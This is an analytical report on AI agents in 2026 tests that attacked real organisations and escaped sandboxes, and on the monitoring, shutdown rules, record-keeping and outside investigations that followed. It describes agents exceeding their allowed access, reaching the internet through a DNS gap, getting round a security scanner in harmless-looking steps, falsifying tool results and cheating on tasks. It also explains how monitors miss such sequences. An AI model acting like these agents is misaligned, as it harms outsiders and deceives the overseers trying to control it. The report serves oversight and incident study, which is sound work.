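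The investigations differ somewhat on how unusual Mythos 5 is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, the model started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI's researchers found the problem particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other companies. Both findings can be true because a model that refuses to continue another model's attack may still begin its own.

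### One vendor, several laboratories

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one partner built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The site had reported in the summer on breaches involving three laboratories and one vendor. The article attributes the incidents to the supply of evaluations rather than to four independent model failures. Kumari also lists Meta's model Muse Spark among cases that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

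The shared vendor matters. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. One misconfiguration can also affect every customer, so a laboratory that finds it should tell the others at once. But deception by their surroundings does not fully explain the models' behavior, if that is what The Next Web means. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and attacked it anyway, and Mythos 5 did something similar at AISI, where nobody had told it that the internet was off.

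### How long each case went unnoticed

Each delay below is the time from the earliest known harmful behaviour to when the organisation running the agents first noticed it. Where only the month is public, the delay is a range.

| Case | Behaviour began | First noticed | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: attack on an open-source project and related actions | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | Alert about Tor traffic | About 3 days |
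| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | Alert about account activity in a later run | More than 8 days |
| Anthropic: earliest of the first three incidents | April | 23–24 July | Review of stored transcripts | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | Review of transcripts that the first search had missed | About 26 to 35 weeks |

Network and security alerts came within days, while people found the cases in transcripts only after months. The delay came from leaving the transcripts unread, rather than from the time needed to search them. Nobody at Anthropic was looking for this behaviour before 23 July, and finding the first three cases then took two days.

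The table also does not show that alerts are enough. Anthropic received no alert in its cases, even though its agents attacked real organisations for hours. Alerts depend on traffic or account activity looking out of place to the people watching the network, and in a hacking test with open internet access, much harmful activity may look normal.

Outsiders sometimes noticed attacks sooner than the organisations running the tests. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, Hugging Face shut its attackers out after two days, and a member of the public identified the malware on GitHub. However, the organisations responsible first learned of the attacks in other ways. The people who noticed an attack may not have known that an AI test was behind it, so better ways to trace and report such attacks might shorten the delays as much as reading more records of the runs would.

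Four cases are too few for reliable averages, and the table leaves out cases that nobody has noticed, which can make a careless organisation look better than a careful one. Suppose two laboratories each have ten incidents, three of which set off an alert after three days. One laboratory never reviews its transcripts, so it reports three incidents with an average delay of three days. The other reviews its archive and finds five more, each 180 days old. It reports eight incidents with an average delay of about 114 days, although it has missed two and the first laboratory has missed seven.

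## Watching runs live and deciding when to stop them

In all four cases, agents had acted against outsiders before the organisation running them noticed anything. A live monitor can shorten that delay because it reads the run while the agent is still working. But a flag helps only if someone acts on it and the agent then stops.

### What a live monitor reads and does

The simplest live monitors judge each command on its own. Others read the whole sequence of commands and results so far, with or without the agent's reasoning. A probe uses the model's activations, so it can react before the agent finishes writing a command.

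Some monitors check each action before the agent can take it. This can prevent harm, but it slows the run. If each check takes five seconds, a run of 1,000 actions takes about 83 minutes longer. If only the 50 actions that reach outside the sandbox have to wait, the delay is about four minutes. Other monitors check actions shortly after the agent takes them. This doesn't slow the agent, but it means the monitor can't stop an action before it happens.

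How often a monitor reads the run also matters. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it took about 25 actions to get from finding the company to downloading its users' email addresses. A monitor that read the run every ten actions would have looked at least twice during that stretch, while one that read it every 100 actions would have had about a one in four chance of looking even once.

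The verdict is usually a severity level with a reason. A minor flag may only go into a log, a more serious one notifies staff, and the worst may pause the run or page someone, which means calling them at any hour. The agent keeps working for as long as all this takes:

time to stop = time to flag + time to notify + time to decide + time to shut down.

Shutting down agents can be slow when many of them share systems. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders had to end the runs, remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload on that family of research models was shut down, but six days later they found and stopped another version.

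### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and is allowed to delete any backup whose original still exists and any original that has a backup. In the morning it deletes a project's backup, which the rules permit, and in the afternoon it deletes the original. A monitor that is given only the second command, and the information that the company backs up every project, will allow it. The project is then lost, although neither command looked wrong by itself.

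A monitor with access to the whole sequence could detect at the second step that the agent had already deleted the backup. A check on single commands could also catch this by looking for the backup before each deletion, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

OpenAI saw real cases of this with an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asks participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other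 participants had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts.

In another case, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read only the individual commands, and not the reasoning, could easily have missed this purpose.

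OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily misbehave again in each replay, so some of the replays without a flag may have contained no misconduct.

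Some of the misses also look more serious than the label suggests. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other OpenAI employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have rated these misses as it did because they caused little harm. They deserve a higher rating as warnings, because the trouble on OpenAI's package server also began with an agent's failed attempt to get somewhere it should not have been.

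OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had made the first safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the tuning also made the monitor miss more. The arrangement also depends on the user, who is usually waiting for the work to be finished. In Anthropic's experiment, testers in a similar position approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

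OpenAI published this post on 20 July, the day its staff found evidence linking their own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By then, the company had already learned to watch long sequences of actions in one part of its work, but the agents in ExploitGym ran without that protection.

### OpenAI's rules before and after July

OpenAI's technical report says that before July the company monitored reasoning mainly in its staff's coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says it also monitored reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models. Both accounts say that much of the work with tools went unmonitored. But if the August post is right, some of the training runs in which agents first misused the package server may have had a monitor, which would make the missed signals in May harder to explain.

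In the new system, small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing power. The investigators examine the commands, the available reasoning and the whole sequence for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs it watches.

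OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule is better than the one OpenAI's responders seem to have followed on 27 June, when they saw no need to stop the run. Responders must now pause a run if they are uncertain, whereas in June they apparently treated uncertainty as a reason to let it continue. However, the first 30 minutes start when the system flags the activity, not when the agent acts, so OpenAI could meet its target even if the alert came a week after the activity.

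Suppose the system shows staff the activity immediately and they use the full hour. The earlier cases show how much difference an hour would have made. The times for the two Claude models assume that their actions were evenly spaced.

| Case | Time available | Would an hour have been soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, from finding a real company to downloading email addresses | 7 to 25 minutes | No |
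| Claude Mythos 5, from choosing its plan to the first installation of its package | 7 to 24 hours | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents, from regaining internet access to the first breach of Hugging Face | 77 hours | Yes |

Paging people would have worked well for the slow attacks but not for the fast one, which the monitor could have stopped only by blocking the action or pausing the run without human approval.

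The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it has covered every use with tools since 7 August. Choosing runs by the model's capability rather than by its task is sensible, because the agent that probed the package server in May had only been asked to fill in a spreadsheet. The requirement still leaves out weaker models, which can also find gaps in a sandbox. OpenAI says its goal is to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

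### What is in place and what is promised

Anthropic says it has introduced more thorough monitoring since its own incidents and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents, and its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. The anti-hacking filters it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, but presumably also the legitimate hacking the tests were meant to measure. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three.

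These results are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as OpenAI's claim about its own monitor, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the tests. Live blocking will probably remain necessary for some time. When Anthropic recreated a broken hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did similar things in roughly 30%.

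AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. After the July alert, its staff ended the runs, isolated the machines, and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

| Organisation | In place | Promised or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of training and evaluations with tools for its stronger models; pages at any hour; an expected pause when staff are unsure | Coverage of all work with tools; automatic termination if nobody answers a page; a way to halt all runs of one kind across the company; fixed severity levels for escalation |
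| Anthropic | More thorough monitoring, including live monitors that can block actions; requirements for outside partners | Monitors of stored transcripts that an agent's reasoning cannot mislead so easily |
| AISI | General security monitoring; fine-grained network controls in evaluations other than its simulated hacking networks | Monitoring built to watch evaluations live; the same network controls for the simulated networks |

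The table records what the organisations say about themselves as of August and September 2026. OpenAI's promises are the most relevant to what happened next because they include most of the mechanisms for stopping a run.

### The run of 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to have access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot questions.

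CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. The first answer from outside arrived at 9:50:23. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02:11, and a person acknowledged it less than three minutes later. The run ended at 12:34:30.

| Interval | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First outside answer to alert | About 12 minutes | 7% |
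| Alert to acknowledgement | Less than 3 minutes | 2% |
| Acknowledgement to stop | About 2 hours 30 minutes | 91% |

Detection was much faster than in July, when it took more than eight days, but the decision to pause the run had improved far less. If staff had followed the August rule, they would have paused the run by about 10:35, two hours earlier than they did, whereas a monitor that reacted instantly would have saved only 12 minutes.

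OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. In August, OpenAI had been working on a mechanism to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. If the September mechanism worked the same way, the quick acknowledgement of the page would have kept it from stopping the run. A safer design would continue the countdown until someone confirms a false alarm or stops the run, since acknowledging a page only shows that someone has seen it.

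CircleID also reports that a later review found other cases of outside access by this route that had not been assigned the expected severity. The 12-minute figure therefore comes from a case in which the alert worked, and is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice the next case.

There may have been an earlier chance to intervene. Before the agent found the gap, it had tried and failed to reach other search engines directly. It had guessed that its task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the questions from the stored web and searched them for the answer. It had also tried to contact a chatbot and been blocked. Any of these actions might be innocent in a search task, and a monitor that paged someone for every failed connection would be useless. But a monitor that looks at whole sequences should catch the combination, which shows that the agent had stopped doing the task as intended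 and was testing its boundaries.

The consequences were small. After a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more, of which 14 contained clues from its task and four asked for ways to reach the web. It never identified the author. OpenAI reasonably called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But the same delay would have been harmful in July, when OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board just 26 minutes after the first breach. They did not run commands on Hugging Face's servers until about 11 hours later, so stopping them after two and three-quarter hours would still have prevented much of the damage.

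The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough if certain assumptions hold. According to the text quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second held on 20 September but was doubtful in the cases with the wrong severity. Detection is useful only if the run is then stopped, so a safety case that relies on detection should also state how long stopping the run may take and who has tested this.

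Within a week, OpenAI had paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It will lift the pause once it has confirmed that the gap is closed and done more security testing. It has added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a fresh run with further alignment work. The model behaved this way even though the reward signal in its training run correctly penalised the behaviour.

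More incidents have come to light since, though some happened before the new monitoring. TechSpot reports that an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Another internal model published a researcher's GitHub access key while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still working through petabytes of agents' logs and had not been as fast as it would have liked. One petabyte would hold about 83 million transcripts of 3 million tokens each, and a backlog of that size is a reason to read runs as they happen.

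### False alarms and the cost of a pause

Live monitoring can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. A rule that gives three teams 30 minutes to investigate each page would soon exhaust them if most pages were false. If the first stage raises 200 false flags a day, as in the earlier example of 20,000 harmless runs, the later stages have to dismiss 199 of them to keep false pages to one a day.

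More stages make this easier, but each can also dismiss a real case. In August, OpenAI published how much compute its system uses, but not its recall or false-alarm rate. With those two numbers, readers could judge whether the 30-minute rule is workable for its staff.

Pauses also interrupt research. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused great cost and delay, and on 18 August a significant number of its workloads were still waiting to restart. Whether a pause is worth it depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let p be that probability, C the cost of a needless pause, and H the harm that a pause would prevent if the alarm is real. Pausing is better on average when

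p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If a needless pause costs $10,000 and a real incident would cost $1 million, staff should pause whenever the probability of a real incident is above about 1%. This supports OpenAI's rule that staff must pause unless they can show that the alarm is false. If the only way to stop one agent is to halt a training run at a cost of $1 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and staff will reasonably hesitate. OpenAI is building a tool to halt runs by type, agent or task, which could help staff stop runs earlier as well as faster because each stop would be cheaper.

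The calculation assumes that the person deciding cares equally about the disruption from pausing a run and the harm from letting it continue. But a pause directly affects the researcher whose experiment stops, while much of the harm would fall on strangers. The same is true of a company with a release date. This is a good reason to give the final say to someone outside the team that owns the run. OpenAI is still defining who may decide what in such cases.

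### Monitors that share the agent's faults

A monitor built from a model similar to the agent's may accept the same bad arguments as the agent. Anthropic's monitor of stored transcripts, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was a simulation. Live monitors that read the agent's reasoning could make the same mistake, and responding faster would not prevent it.

OpenAI's first stage reads activations instead of text, which may help. Anthropic found weak signs in Mythos 5's activations that the model recognised real systems while it wrote about simulated ones. But if a model does not internally distinguish a forbidden target from a permitted one, its activations may contain nothing for the classifier to detect.

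Rules that need no interpretation are a useful supplement. A network control can stop any run that reaches an address outside a permitted list, whatever the agent believes about its surroundings. It won't catch an agent that misbehaves within the permitted addresses, as the July agents did when they used a package server as a message board. It can also have gaps, like the one the agent got through on 20 September. In that case, the monitor caught what the network filter had let through, but the automatic shutdown failed, and confusion over whether to end the run added to the delay.

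## How long transcripts are kept and which outsiders may read them

OpenAI could time the events of 20 September to the second because it had kept the records of that run. Outsiders can check such an account only if the company still has the records and allows access to them. So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how long to keep records and who may read them.

### What an investigator needs

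A transcript is often not enough to explain an incident. The table lists what Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers include in an incident report, and what else they recommend keeping in case investigators ask for it.

| Material | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
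| System documentation | The exact version of the model and system, links to public documentation, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training data and methods, evaluation results, and a list of changes for each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and whether it needs a login | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

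The logs should cover the scaffold and the safety filters as well as the model, because a fault in any of them can cause an incident. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because it never receives some of the error messages.

Records of a tool's state were especially valuable in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the part of the package server that held the agents' message board. METR could estimate how much was missing from its transcripts only because it could compare them with this copy.

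Investigators may also need to run the agent again. Anthropic's replays of the Claude Mythos 5 run, for example, required the model as well as the transcript. Ezell and colleagues note that a rerun can require the same model version and software environment, and they recommend that developers set up secure access for serious cases.

### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic's policy in 2025, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

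That policy was not designed for a company's own tests, and it would have worked for only some of the 2026 cases. Thirty days would have been enough for AISI's incident and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which the organisations running the agents noticed in under two weeks. It would have been too short for Anthropic's runs from January and April, and for OpenAI's search of training runs going back to May. Even six months would have been too short for the January run, which Anthropic's staff found in August.

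Nobody had detected a violation, so extending the retention period that follows detection would not have saved these transcripts. Keeping all transcripts of sandboxed tests for several years therefore seems better. The text is cheap to store and usually contains less personal data than customers' sessions. Ezell and colleagues also favour longer periods where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, and a hacking test without safety filters is an obvious example.

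Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggest strict rules about who qualifies.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. They planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August to clear up questions about how it had chosen the transcripts, and again on 15–16 August to work with a fuller set.

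OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question and had an interest in the answer, because a faulty test takes some of the blame off the model. But it was also a good question, since the impossible tasks seem to have started much of the cheating.

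The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with unredacted transcripts and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They had to ask for data from OpenAI's systems because they could not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty passages of raw reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states at the front of the report whether it thinks important information is missing without the text disclosing the omission.

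### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before this agreement, METR published its own proposal for investigations after incidents, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic record of cases in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. In May, METR had already reported 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions.

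| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
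| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR also wants investigators to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining, to see which parts produced the behaviour.

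The Decoder notes that METR also sees a use for narrower initial investigations, which can provide basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits that description and was a reasonable way to start, but nobody outside OpenAI has done the fuller investigation METR had in mind.

### Whether this counts as independent

Critics of the arrangement point out that OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the transcripts, could edit what the investigators published, and could decline to invite them next time. The dates left out the early misuse of the package server in May and the later period when agents had the most control over OpenAI's own systems. Some critics think the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they saw how much lay outside their scope. Others want something closer to an air-accident investigation, in which the airline can't edit the findings.

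METR replies that OpenAI was very forthcoming, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and brought outsiders in during its own investigation. METR calls this an excellent precedent. But it acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims.

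That admission supports part of the criticism, because readers can't tell which judgement calls it affected. It matters more for the report's tone and emphasis, on which OpenAI also gave feedback, than for findings such as the number of transcripts with falsified tool calls. But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account and might never have learned that transcripts contained falsified results. The investigators' complaints about missing data also got them a much larger set of transcripts. The report is valuable, but it can't replace an investigation that a company has no power to limit.

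### Anthropic's offer and what followed

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, though both must agree to an extension.

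Anthropic also published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, so that others could build on its analysis. This gives outsiders much more to read than thirty passages. But the four incidents comprised seven runs, and the public still has to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of the other six.

METR has since published two other assessments of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

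METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could tell readers about the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

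ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in her own name that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control.

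The redacted assessment is an example of this. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If so, readers who can't see that evidence have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. The same would be true of a report on an agent's motives that paraphrased all the agent's reasoning. McCandlish's argument applies more strongly to information about how to build models faster than to the record of an attack. Anthropic evidently considered the risk of publishing one such record acceptable, even though its competitors could read it.

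### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announces that the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

NDTV reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

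Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level.
- The middle level offers more information and allows publication without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge.
- The highest is METR's, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

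NDTV's account does not mention transcripts. METR's staff can probably read transcripts of sandboxed tests, because Anthropic's risk assessors would need them for their own work. But customer data is off limits, so METR could not directly check how agents behave in customers' sessions. Model architecture is also off limits, so if a model's design makes its reasoning harder to monitor, as some suspect of GPT-6 Astra, METR might notice the change but be unable to investigate the cause.

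A permanent team doesn't have to wait for a company to discover an incident and then negotiate terms. If METR's staff can search stored test runs, they might find a case like January's before Anthropic does. But the arrangement is voluntary, and NDTV reports that experts have questioned the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers. Both companies earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

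### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires log-keeping only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12), and providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). An agent in a hacking test is not normally a high-risk system. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so the term probably does not cover an agent that reached the internet by accident.

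The Next Web explains that a separate rule, Article 55, obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work in the July attack. OpenAI may still have to report the attack, however, because some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. An honest report on their part in it would have to describe what the other agents did.

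Incident reports are also limited by the records behind them. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice that asks for the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that has deleted its transcripts could meet that requirement with very little detail.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not customers can use them. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them and say whether each incident involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027.

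The California law defines these incidents narrowly, and most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The category closest to the July attack covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsified tool calls might qualify, since ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could dispute that they showed such a risk. A developer that must report an incident can send a short description without any transcripts.

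Neither the EU's Act nor California's requires a company to keep the transcripts of an unreleased model's sandboxed runs for any set period. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has called for a legal duty to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked the agents to do. Full publication would let anyone check a company's account, but it could also expose working attack methods and stolen passwords. A duty to keep the transcripts and give them to an official investigator would avoid most of that risk.

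For now, state authorities in the US are relying on demands to individual companies. Alabama's subpoena and the 15 states' instruction to preserve documents could cover OpenAI's internal tests even if the models never go on sale. But both came after the attack, and they can't recover anything OpenAI had already deleted.
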